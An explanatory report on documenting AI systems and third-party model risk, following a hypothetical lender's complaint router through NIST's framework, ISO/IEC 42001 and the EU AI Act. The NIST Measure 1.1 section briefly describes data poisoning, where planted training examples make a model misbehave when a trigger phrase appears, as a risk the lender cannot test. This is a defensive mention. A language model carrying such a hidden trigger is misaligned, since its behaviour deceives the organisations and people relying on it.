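# Documenting AI systems and managing the risks of third-party and pre-trained models

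## Who documents AI systems, for whom, and how suppliers fit in

AI documentation is the written record of how an organisation built, tested and uses an AI system. It covers the data the model learned from, the assumptions its makers worked under, the test results, and the outside models, datasets and services that the system depends on. These outside components matter more than they once did because few organisations now build a whole system themselves. Most start from a pre-trained model, one that someone has already trained, and use it as it is or adapt it. They therefore take on the consequences of work they did not do and often cannot see. A third party is any outside source of a model, data, software or service, whether paid or free. How well an organisation can manage the risks from third parties depends a good deal on what they wrote down and passed on.

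### From data supplier to deployer

At first, one organisation, often one researcher, collected the data, trained the machine learning model and tested it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this work came to be divided among organisations. Data work was the first to move outside, through public datasets such as ImageNet and paid labelling services such as Mechanical Turk. Researchers then found ways to adapt an existing model to a new task, so another organisation could do the expensive first round of training. After 2022, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT made this an ordinary way to build a product. The paper gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains a language model. The app's developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use, with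 data from two unrelated hospitals. This involves four organisations, not counting the sources of the first company's training text or the firms that rent out the computers.

An AI system involves roughly five roles. A data supplier collects or labels data. A model developer trains a base model on that data. An adapter fine-tunes the base model, and a system builder combines the fine-tuned model with other software, such as filters and the screens staff use. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work. One organisation can hold several of these roles. "Upstream" means towards the suppliers and "downstream" means towards the users.

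Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to chart the entire supply chain, including chip makers, cloud companies and investors. Starting from 36 large model providers, they searched the web for news reports, press releases and company posts from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after dropping those that rarely appear. Some of the links form loops, so the supply chain is not strictly linear. The map misses private deals that leave no trace in public documents, and it is less complete for most deployers, who are further from the large model providers.

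### A lender and its complaint letters

A hypothetical lender wants to route each complaint letter it receives to the right department. It downloaded a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Another company had trained this base model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The lender fine-tuned it on 40,000 past letters to route new ones. It also screens the letters for account numbers with a vendor's filter, an online service that runs on the vendor's computers.

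The lender is the adapter, system builder and deployer. It has a contract with one of its two direct suppliers, the vendor. The other, the base model's developer, published the model online and may not know that the lender exists.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers, websites and labelling firms that supplied data | Their own text or labels | What else went into the training data, and which models learned from it |
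| Company that trained the base model | The 15 trillion tokens, its training methods, its own tests | The lender's letters, purpose and errors |
| Filter vendor | How the filter works, its test results, the text that customers send | What the lender does with the filter's output |
| Lender | The base model's file, the 40,000 letters, the behaviour of the whole system | The base model's training data, the inside of the filter |
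| Borrowers who complain | The reply they receive | That a model sorted their letter |

An organisation typically knows its direct inputs, sometimes knows what went into those, and rarely knows anything further back. Hopkins and colleagues call links between components beyond this range "hidden interactions". Suppose some borrowers posted their complaint letters on a consumer forum, and the base model's developer included the forum in its training data. If the lender then tests its router on the same letters, the score may be too high because the model was trained on them. The lender could not detect this overlap from its own files.

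The same thing happens with instructions. Many products built on language models carry a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's text, and each company along the supply chain may add its own. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company sees only the prompts it added, and connects this to what researchers call the "accountability horizon", the limit of how far an organisation can see along its own supply chain. If the lender's filter runs on a language model from a company other than the filter's supplier, the lender may be unable to see the prompts that either company added.

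*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the user. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only once the system is in use. Better documentation from suppliers would solve the first problem but do much less for the other two, because suppliers cannot document risks they have not noticed. To find those risks, the user has to test the assembled system.

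*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Widder and Nafus, who found that engineers in fragmented supply chains tend to see the important ethical responsibilities as belonging to someone else in the chain. A base-model developer can reasonably hold that only the lender knows how it will use the model, while the lender can reasonably hold that only the developer knows what went into it. Both are right, so nobody does the checking unless somebody writes this information down and hands it over.

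### Why a pre-trained model is unlike bought software

A pre-trained model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data. Even its developer finds out what it does largely by trying it, and cannot trace a fault to particular lines of code. Companies that buy ordinary software often cannot see inside it, since many vendors keep their source code secret. But people wrote that code to do specified things, and the vendor's engineers can usually find the lines responsible when the program misbehaves.

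Hopkins and colleagues compare ordinary components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, and AI components to a blended soup. Once the lender has fine-tuned the base model, it cannot easily tell which behaviour came from the 15 trillion tokens and which from the letters. More formally, they argue that two different histories of data and training can produce models that behave identically. The history therefore cannot be identified from behaviour alone, and may be impossible to recover if nobody recorded it at the time.

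If a complaint letter averages about 400 tokens, the lender's 40,000 letters contain 16 million tokens, or one for roughly every 940,000 tokens in the base model's training data. Each token in the letters has far more influence than one in the base data, because the letters come last in training and bear directly on the task. Still, the router was trained almost entirely on text that the lender has never seen and could not read through even if it had a copy.

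Choices made in developing a base model also affect the models fine-tuned from it. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, base models that met certain fairness standards led to fine-tuned models with a different trade-off between fairness and performance, even when the downstream developer used another definition of fairness. A developer who doesn't know about the earlier choice will have trouble explaining the result.

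The supplier may also not have tested the model for the buyer's use. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) warns that a model is unlikely to work well where its use does not match the data its developers trained and tested it on. It cites a study of three commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. The systems were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33% of the time for darker-skinned women, a gap that a single average score would have hidden from a buyer. The lender's base model may well come with excellent scores on exam questions and programming, but those scores give little idea of whether it can tell a disputed fee from a report of fraud in a long, angry letter.

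### What the records are for

Records first help the lender choose a model. The lender can compare candidates on licence, languages, test results and stated purpose without having to try them all. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a common format to allow this sort of comparison.

After adopting a model, an organisation can use its documentation to check the limits of safe use. Mitchell and colleagues give "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" as one sample warning. A lender that found this warning in its base model's documentation would know to be careful when using the model on two-sentence complaints from its website.

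Records are probably most useful when something breaks. If the router starts sending letters about bereavement to the sales team, the lender needs to know which version of the base model it downloaded, which letters it used for training, what the test results were before the trouble started, and whether the vendor has since changed the filter. The downloaded model stays the same until the lender replaces it, but the vendor can change the filter overnight without the lender doing anything.

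Finally, the lender may have to show a regulator who tested the system, what they found, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Dated notes from the time are much better evidence than an account assembled after a complaint. A long supply chain makes even an honest account harder to give. Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations of a model's decisions become less faithful as the chain gets longer or wider.

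Gebru and colleagues add that datasheets benefit the people who write them. They want dataset creators to read through the questions before collecting any data, so that an awkward answer can still change the plan, and for that reason they do not want people to automate the writing. They also acknowledge that a datasheet is the creator's own account and does not prove what a dataset contains, so readers have to decide how far to trust it.

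### Who gets to read them

How much a record contains depends heavily on its audience. Internal records are the fullest and include training logs, failed tests and arguments about whether to launch. Suppliers give customers a selection of these records, often under a confidentiality agreement. Records that go only to regulators can include trade secrets that no customer could obtain, because the regulator has a duty to keep them confidential. Companies trim public records, such as the page beside a downloadable model, because anyone can read them, including competitors and attackers.

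As a result, the lender can bargain with the filter vendor for test reports and notice of changes, but it has only what the developer chose to publish about the base model, even though the system depends far more on that model.

Mitchell and colleagues allowed for this reticence from the beginning. Their format has a heading for training data, with a note that the information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they say that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques. This was a sensible concession if they wanted companies to use the format. But it lets developers withhold information that downstream organisations have no other way to get.

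### Where the practice came from

Banks were documenting their models before most AI developers were. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. At the time, these were mostly statistical models for things like credit and pricing. The supervisors wanted documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked and where it might fail, and they expected banks to check models they had bought as well as those they had built.

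Machine-learning researchers approached the problem separately, borrowing an idea from electronics. Every capacitor or chip comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so engineers can build circuits with parts they didn't make. In March 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should have one too. Their questions follow the dataset's life, covering why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and distributed it, and who will maintain it. They worded the questions so that a yes or no answer would not be enough.

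Model cards followed in October 2018, from some of the same authors, and were presented at a conference in January 2019. A model card describes the trained model itself in one or two pages, covering who made it, its intended and unsuitable uses, how its makers tested it, and how well it did. Mitchell and colleagues particularly wanted separate results for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and race, so that an average could not hide a failure. They listed a wide readership, from developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Partnership on AI's *Research Themes on Documentation for Transparency* describes records of models and whole systems as growing out of the earlier work on datasets.

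Both ideas caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each paper has more than 2,000 citations and that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends datasheets, and proposes that organisations keep any training dataset without one out of their registries. Citations and adoption show that the formats are familiar, but not how well people fill them in.

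### Guidance, standards and law

The main frameworks that call for such records differ in legal force:

- The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 and is now revising, is voluntary guidance.
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of December 2023 for how an organisation manages AI, is certifiable, meaning that an outside auditor can attest that the organisation meets it.
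- The EU AI Act of 2024 is law, with fines for those who break it.
- The US bank guidance is supervisory guidance, a statement of what bank examiners expect to find; a new version replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports.

The supply chain affects all of them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), for instance, observes that people in charge of one part of the process often cannot fully see or control the others.

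Recent US documents refer to artificial intelligence as "Super Intelligence" (SI). President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the old term with the new one, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The change applies to federal agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes. Some agencies still use both names, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old one.

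In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so the new usage can mislead. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) on banks' use of AI in normal business. The federal definition of Super Intelligence also covers the lender's letter router.

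## What NIST and ISO ask organisations to document

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists, in 72 short items, what an organisation should have in place, such as a clear division of responsibilities. About half of the items call for documentation. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of every size and sector, so it does not prescribe the form or length of records. Most of the practical detail is in the Playbook, a free online companion in which NIST suggests actions and questions for each item. NIST's documentation templates are a separate project.

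### The four functions

NIST sorts the items into four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, its division of responsibilities and how much risk its leaders will accept. "Map" establishes what a particular system is for, whom it could affect and what it is made of. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing, both before launch and regularly afterwards. "Manage" covers responding to the risks found, by reducing them, passing them to someone else, accepting them or switching the system off. NIST expects most organisations to begin with govern and then map, but they may choose another order. They should repeat the work as the system and its surroundings change.

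Each item has a number, such as Map 1.1. Documentation comes up in 15 of the 18 map items and 15 of the 22 measure items, but only 4 of the 13 manage items and 3 of the 19 govern items (although the policies the govern items call for are themselves documents). Most of the documentation therefore comes from working out what a system is for and testing it.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next version of its framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Version 1.0 is still the current edition, and everything below refers to it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The items below on tests, inventories and suppliers do not mention these subjects.

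### Assumptions and intended use

Under Map 1.1, an organisation documents the system's intended purpose, its users, the setting, the laws that apply, the possible good and bad effects, and the assumptions behind all this. Map 3.3 adds the scope of the application, which should follow from what the system has shown it can do. For the lender, a good record might begin like this:

> The router sends English-language complaint letters from borrowers to one of nine departments. Staff can send a letter back if it reaches the wrong department. The router does not decide complaints or rank them by urgency. We assume that next year's letters will resemble those of the past three years.

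This is short, but a reader could use it to raise an objection. If the lender starts offering mortgages, for instance, the last sentence becomes false and somebody should retest the router. A reader couldn't tell that from "The system improves complaint handling".

The Playbook's chapter on this function, NIST's *Map*, suggests that a project team state the minimum the system must do to be worth having, consider whether a method without AI would be more trustworthy, and record whether the system supports human decisions or replaces them. NIST also suggests reviewing "off-label" uses, meaning uses outside the intended ones, and documenting what the organisation decided about them. For example, if the lender's marketing department asks to use the router to find customers who are about to leave, the lender should record its answer and the reasons for it.

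Map 2.2 covers the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. NIST suggests documenting the settings and conditions outside the intended use, in the Playbook's text for this item, which myctrl.tools reprints. Designers first define the limits, then confirm and refine them by testing. The lender might list badly scanned handwriting, letters in Spanish and letters that contain two complaints. It should also record what staff do with such letters, since NIST warns in the same text that people may trust a system's output too much or too little.

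Map 2.3 covers whether the testing plan is sound, including how the organisation chose its data and whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Suppose the lender counts a letter as correctly routed if the router picks the department that handled it in the past. If clerks used to send 5% of letters to the wrong place, the test would count the router as correct when it repeated their mistakes. A good record would state where the "right" answers came from and how many somebody had checked.

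Intended use is harder to document for developers of general-purpose models because they do not know what their customers will build. The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has published a profile, or adaptation of the framework to a particular technology, for these developers. The profile's January 2025 edition is more specific than NIST and says developers should identify the uses, misuses and abuses they can reasonably foresee. The base model's developer could foresee that companies would use the model to sort letters, even if the developer had never heard of the lender.

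### Tests

Measure 2.1 calls for a record of the test data, metrics and tools. Measure 2.3 requires the organisation to show how well the system performs in conditions similar to those where it will be used. Measure 2.5 calls for evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and for a record of the limits on applying the results in other conditions. NIST also asks organisations to report measures of uncertainty with performance results.

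The record should let a colleague repeat the test. Suppose the lender tests the router on 2,000 letters that it kept out of the fine-tuning data, and the router sends 91% of them to the right department. The record should include the dates of the letters, how the lender selected them, the versions of the router and the filter, and who ran the test. If the letters are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way. But perhaps only 60 of the letters concern a bereavement, and the router gets 48 of those right, which is 80% with a margin of about 10 points. A record that gives only the overall score would leave out both the weaker result and the small number of letters it is based on.

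The filter needs a separate test under the lender's conditions. The vendor may have tested it on typed text, while many of the lender's letters arrive as scans in which the software has misread some digits. The vendor's results would then be a poor guide to how many account numbers the filter misses.

Under Measure 2.9, the organisation should explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context. Nobody can fully explain how a model with 7 billion parameters reaches a decision, but the lender can document the model's type, how the lender trained it, and the score below which a letter goes to a clerk instead. It can also tell staff what the score means. They cannot assume that a score of 0.9 means the router is right nine times out of ten unless the lender has checked.

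Measure 1.1 is perhaps the most useful item for anyone who depends on outside models. The organisation chooses ways to measure its risks, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. The Playbook suggests giving the reason. For the lender, one such risk is data poisoning, where somebody plants examples in the training data to make the model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears. The lender does not have the 15 trillion tokens of training data, so it cannot search them, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase. Its entry could read: "We have not tested for this and know of no reliable way to do so. We limit the damage by letting the router choose only among nine departments."

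The Berkeley profile also recommends tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure, such as data poisoning. This keeps readers from mistaking an empty row in a test report for a clean result.

### Inventory

An organisation can use an inventory to see which systems it has to document. Govern 1.6 calls for a way to keep an inventory and enough resources to do so. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook's chapter on that function, describes an inventory as an organised database that may hold system documentation, incident plans, links to code and the names of people to contact. People should be able to use it to look up facts about one model, such as when it was last updated, and about all models together, such as how many are in use.

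NIST prefers a full inventory, with high-risk systems as the minimum, and warns that a partial one may be less valuable. It also suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory. The lender could enter its system as one line reading "complaint router, complaints department", but a useful entry would name the base model and its exact version, the fine-tuning data, the filter and its vendor, the owner, the date of the last test and the location of the full records.

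NIST made this more specific for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) in its Generative AI Profile of July 2024. The profile suggests that inventory entries include the underlying model, its version and how the organisation accesses it. Entries can also cover known faults, the origin of data and any special rights over it. NIST adds that organisations should define which generative AI inside other software they will exempt from the inventory. Without such a rule, the lender might list its router but forget the filter, or the writing assistant that came with an update to its email program.

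### Third parties and pre-trained models

NIST spreads its requirements on outside suppliers over three functions. The lender's records could look like this:

| Item | Subject | What the lender could record |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1 | Policy on third-party risks, including infringement of others' rights | Nobody uses an outside model, paid or free, until a named person has read its licence and documentation and a team has tested it |
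| Govern 6.2 | Plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems | If the filter stops working, clerks black out account numbers by hand |
| Map 4.1 | Technology and legal risks of each component | The base model's licence, the gaps in what its developer has disclosed, and whether the vendor keeps the text of letters |
| Map 4.2 | Internal controls on each component | Every week, a clerk checks 50 letters that have passed through the filter |
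| Manage 3.1 | Regular monitoring of third-party resources | The results of those checks, notices from the vendor, and what the lender did about them |
| Manage 3.2 | Monitoring of pre-trained models | The router's monthly error rate and any newly reported faults in the base model |

NIST suggests that organisations govern third-party systems and data as they would their own, and explicitly includes open-source software and public data. The lender therefore has no reason to govern the base model less strictly because it was free. Its policy should cover knowledge of the outside system's training data, algorithms, assumptions and limits, as well as thorough testing and clear instructions for use.

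For Manage 3.1, NIST lists irregular releases, sparse documentation and poor management of changes as warning signs in suppliers' products. It suggests giving suppliers and users a way to report faults, and retiring third-party systems whose risks exceed what the organisation will tolerate. It also recommends starting with risks involving physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance and harm to people. The lender should therefore investigate the leak of account numbers before the router's speed.

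Manage 3.2 is the only one of the 72 items that mentions pre-trained models, and it calls for monitoring without requiring a record. NIST's Playbook fills part of this gap. It suggests marking pre-trained models in the inventory, monitoring them independently, and documenting and fixing the risks that arise from them. Monitoring a downloaded model is useful even though the file does not change, because the letters it processes change and researchers discover faults in old models. A model that performed well two years ago may do badly on complaints about a new product.

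The Playbook's questions for this item fit a downstream organisation less well. One is about how the organisation has documented the sources, origins and transformations of its data. The lender can answer that for its 40,000 letters but not for the base model's training text. NIST acknowledges that missing documentation makes pre-trained models harder to deploy and the cause of a failure harder to find. It does not suggest how an organisation should get the missing information when the supplier refuses to provide it.

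One option is not to use the model. In the Playbook, NIST says that an organisation may consider a "no-go" decision when mapping a system's risks is prohibitively difficult. This would be excessive for a router whose mistakes a clerk can correct, but it might be right if the lender wanted the same base model to decide who gets a loan.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST released the Generative AI Profile, also known as NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile is meant for use across sectors and covers activities such as acquiring a system. It contains about 200 suggested actions, linked to items in the main framework. According to the profile's introduction, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, the working group focused on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and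 incident disclosure, and left other matters to later revisions.

Several of the actions directly concern third-party models. Under Manage 3.1, an organisation reviews their model cards and similar documents. It also reassesses the risks after fine-tuning a model, and whenever it uses one for a purpose the original tests did not cover. Both conditions apply to the lender. The developer of its base model may have tested the model's tendency to give dangerous advice, for example, but those results describe the model before the lender fine-tuned it on complaint letters.

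Under Manage 3.2, the organisation documents how it adapted a pre-trained model, including any changes to the data and settings. The lender would record the exact file it started from, the letters it used and those it removed, the training settings, the date, and the test results before and after. NIST also notes that it is useful to keep access to the unadapted model. If the router starts confusing fraud with disputed fees, the lender can run the same letters through the base model to see whether the confusion was there from the start. Keeping a copy of the original file is easy, and without one the lender can't make this comparison if the developer withdraws the model.

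Another action under Manage 3.2 is harder: recording the sources and types of the pre-trained model's training data, the data's possible biases, and how the developer trained the model. The lender can copy what the developer published and write "not disclosed" for the rest, with the date it looked or asked. This at least lets a later reader distinguish information that the supplier withheld from information that nobody tried to find.

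For Govern 6.2, NIST suggests documenting incidents that involve third-party data and systems, and identifying where the organisation relies on them too heavily. It also suggests testing the fallback, which may be manual work. For instance, a one-day trial of the plan to have clerks black out account numbers might show that they can process only a fifth of the letters.

Most of these actions fall to the organisation that receives the model, but NIST also addresses suppliers. Under Manage 1.4, suppliers document the risks that remain for those who acquire their systems, though the wording does not require them to give that record to the customer. Under Govern 4.2, teams communicate more broadly about the impacts of their technology.

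The Berkeley profile is again more specific. It assigns a risk management task to organisations that have enough information or capability to act on it, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. This rule is sensible, though nobody can enforce it. It means that the base model's developer should examine the training data and the lender should test the router on letters. Neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other, as Widder and Nafus found engineers doing.

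### How ISO/IEC 42001 compares

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation compares the controls it has chosen with the 38 listed in an annex and writes a "statement of applicability" giving its reasons for including or excluding each one.

The controls overlap a good deal with NIST's items:

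| Subject | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, assumptions, limits and scope (Map 1.1, 2.2, 3.3) | Documented requirements for the system; use in line with its intended purpose |
| Data | How the organisation collected and selected data (Map 2.3) | Separate controls on acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation |
| Tests | Test data, metrics, results, and risks left unmeasured (Measure 1.1 to 2.9) | Documented measures for verification and validation, with criteria for using them |
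| Inventory | A list of AI systems (Govern 1.6) | A record of the data, tools, computing and people that a system needs |
| Suppliers | Policies, risks, controls and monitoring, with an item on pre-trained models | Allocated responsibilities, and a process for keeping suppliers' products in line with the organisation's own approach |
| Documents for others | Mostly left to the organisation | Technical documentation for each relevant group, such as users, partners and supervisors |

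ISO asks for more documentation of data than NIST does. An organisation has to document how it acquired and selected the data for a system, what data quality it required, and how it chose its methods of preparing the data. It also needs a process for recording, throughout the system's life, where the data came from. The lender would need to record which years the 40,000 letters came from, why it left some out, and how it removed names and account numbers.

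ISO also goes further on sharing information, as it asks the organisation to work out what technical documentation each group needs and provide it in a suitable form. If the base model's developer followed the standard, it would at least have to decide what companies such as the lender should receive, though it could still decide that they need very little.

NIST's guidance is more useful than ISO's for pre-trained models. ISO's supplier control is broad enough to cover them, but only in general terms, and the accompanying guidance is written for suppliers that the organisation can influence. Under that guidance, an organisation should require a supplier to correct a component that does not perform as intended. The lender can demand this of the filter vendor, but its only contract with the base model's developer is a licence, and the developer owes it no repairs. NIST suggests testing a model,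 recording how it was adapted and keeping the original, all of which the lender can do without the developer's help.

NIST's texts are free. ISO charges for its standard, which is the only one of the two that organisations can be certified against. The two are compatible, and an organisation could use ISO's controls to structure the work and NIST's Playbook to decide what goes into each record.

### Can thin paperwork satisfy them?

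An organisation could meet the wording of many NIST items with a very short statement. For Measure 2.5, the lender could write: "We tested the router and found it valid and reliable. Results may differ for other kinds of letters." This covers validity, reliability and the limits of the test, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. NIST does not set a minimum number of test letters or an acceptable error rate, and it does not check what organisations write. It says that the Playbook is not a checklist and that readers may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

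Supporters of a flexible framework reply that a fixed list would waste effort. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software industry, argued in comments on NIST's draft publications that the framework had caught on partly because of its flexibility. It quoted NIST's reasoning that flexibility matters most where impacts are hard to foresee and uses are still changing. SIIA's support is unsurprising, since its members would bear the cost of stricter requirements, but the argument has merit. A shop that uses a model to sort its stock photographs should not need the same documentation as a hospital that uses one to read scans. NIST accordingly suggests in the Playbook giving each system a risk score, roughly impact multiplied by likelihood, and devoting more resources to those that score higher.

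The weakness is that the organisation assigns its own score and needs some of the records to do so accurately. Suppose the lender rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It regards a misrouted letter as a minor delay, with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 3, and the score of 6 seems to justify brief documentation. The lender therefore skips reading a few hundred letters to write a proper account of the router's use. If it had read them first, it would have found some from customers reporting fraud in progress, who could lose their savings during a two-day delay. The impact would then have been 5 and the score 15, and the lender would have seen that it needed fuller documentation.

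Flexibility therefore justifies varying the amount of testing and detail, but not skipping the basic account of what a system does, whom it affects and what it is made of. For the router, that account might take two pages.

It also helps to record what the organisation left out and why. NIST's Measure 1.1 calls for this only for risks that the organisation does not measure. ISO requires it for any control in its annex that the organisation omits, so outsiders can see the omission and challenge it. An organisation can still give a weak reason, or set up a supplier process that only files whatever the supplier sends.

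Someone other than the author has to read the records critically. In Measure 1.3, NIST asks that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. Such a reader would ask how many letters the lender tested, when, and what happened to the ones the router got wrong, none of which is in the two-sentence record above. Such review matters more now that some laws reward organisations for following NIST's framework, because companies with sparse records have a reason to claim they follow it.

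## What the law requires in writing in the EU and the US

The EU AI Act requires many of the records that NIST only recommends. It has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, and another for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many systems. Most duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that places a system or model on the market, or puts a system into service, under its own name. A company that builds a system for its own staff is therefore both provider and deployer. The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states have passed narrower ones.

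If the lender has customers in both the EU and the US, the law requires much less documentation for its router than NIST recommends, and entitles the lender to less information about the base model than it would like.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under *Article 6* of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an independent body to check, such as certain medical devices. Or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including evaluating people's creditworthiness), law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

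A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing material for an assessment. The provider must document this judgement before launch, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to national authorities on request. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exception.

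The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue fuller guidelines with examples, but did not publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the law firm William Fry, summarises what the draft means for lenders. A credit-scoring model is high-risk whether the lender built it or bought it. A system used only for pricing or intended mainly to detect fraud is not high-risk. If a system has a broad purpose that includes one high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk.

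The lender's router chooses a department and does not assess whether the borrower can repay. Its purpose is not on the list, so the lender does not need an exception and has no legal duty to document why the router is not high-risk. A dated note of two or three sentences would still be sensible, because purposes change. The credit department might want the router to flag letters from borrowers who seem short of money, so that the department can lower their credit limits. The router would then probably be evaluating creditworthiness, which would make the whole router high-risk.

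Sorting the documents that arrive with loan applications is a less clear case. The Act's preamble gives classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. A lender that relied on the exception for such tasks would have to document its reasoning and register the system.

### The technical file

The provider of a high-risk system must prepare a technical file before launch and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to check. Providers must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to supply. The 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized.

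The contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. To see what they involve, suppose the lender fine-tunes a second model from the same base model to estimate whether applicants will repay their loans:

| Part of the file | What the lender would document for the loan scorer |
|---|---|
| General description | Purpose, version, hardware, connections to other software, what staff see on screen |
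| Design | How the scorer works, the main choices and the reasons for them, assumptions about the applicants, any trade-offs |
| Pre-trained components | Which outside models or tools the lender used, and how it integrated or modified them |
| Data | Datasheets on the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of past loan records |
| Tests | Data, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
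| Performance | Expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Oversight and security | How staff can interpret and correct a score, protection against attack |
| Changes and monitoring | Changes over the system's life, and a plan for checking performance after launch |

This is much more specific than NIST's items. The lender would need the logs and a signed report to support a statement that the scorer was "valid and reliable", and it would have to explain why its metrics suit the system. For example, if 95% of past borrowers repaid, a scorer that approved everyone would be 95% accurate but useless, because it would not identify any of the borrowers who defaulted.

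Only one clause covers pre-trained components, and it mostly concerns the provider's own work. The lender could satisfy it fully by stating which version of the base model it downloaded, when it did so, and which loan records it used for further training. The requirement for datasheets is harder to interpret because it covers "the training data sets used", but only "where relevant", and it is unclear whether this includes the 15 trillion tokens used to train the base model. The lender could hardly write a datasheet for text it has never seen, so it would have to document its own data properly, attach whatever the base model's developer had published and identify the gaps.

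A national authority may be able to fill some of those gaps without the lender's help. It can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to obtain information from the base model's developer. The authority might then assess the lender's scorer using facts about the base model that the lender does not have.

### Instructions for deployers

Article 13 of the Act deals with what a deployer receives. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They cover:

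- who the provider is and how to contact it
- the system's intended purpose, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could reduce them
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- requirements for the input data, and relevant information about the data used for training and testing
- how to interpret the output and oversee the system
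- the computing resources, maintenance and updates it needs, and how to collect its logs

If the lender bought a loan scorer instead of building one, it would receive these instructions but not the whole technical file. This is reasonable because a loan officer needs to know when a score is unreliable and does not need the test logs. However, unless its contract provides for more, the lender has to trust the vendor's summary of tests it cannot inspect.

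Article 13 does not cover the lender's account-number filter because the filter is not high-risk. The vendor therefore has no duty under the article to supply instructions or test results, so the lender has to negotiate for them.

### When the high-risk rules start

The high-risk rules have not yet started to apply. They were due to do so on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The reasons it gives are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The dates now are:

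| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models that go on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products and their safety components |

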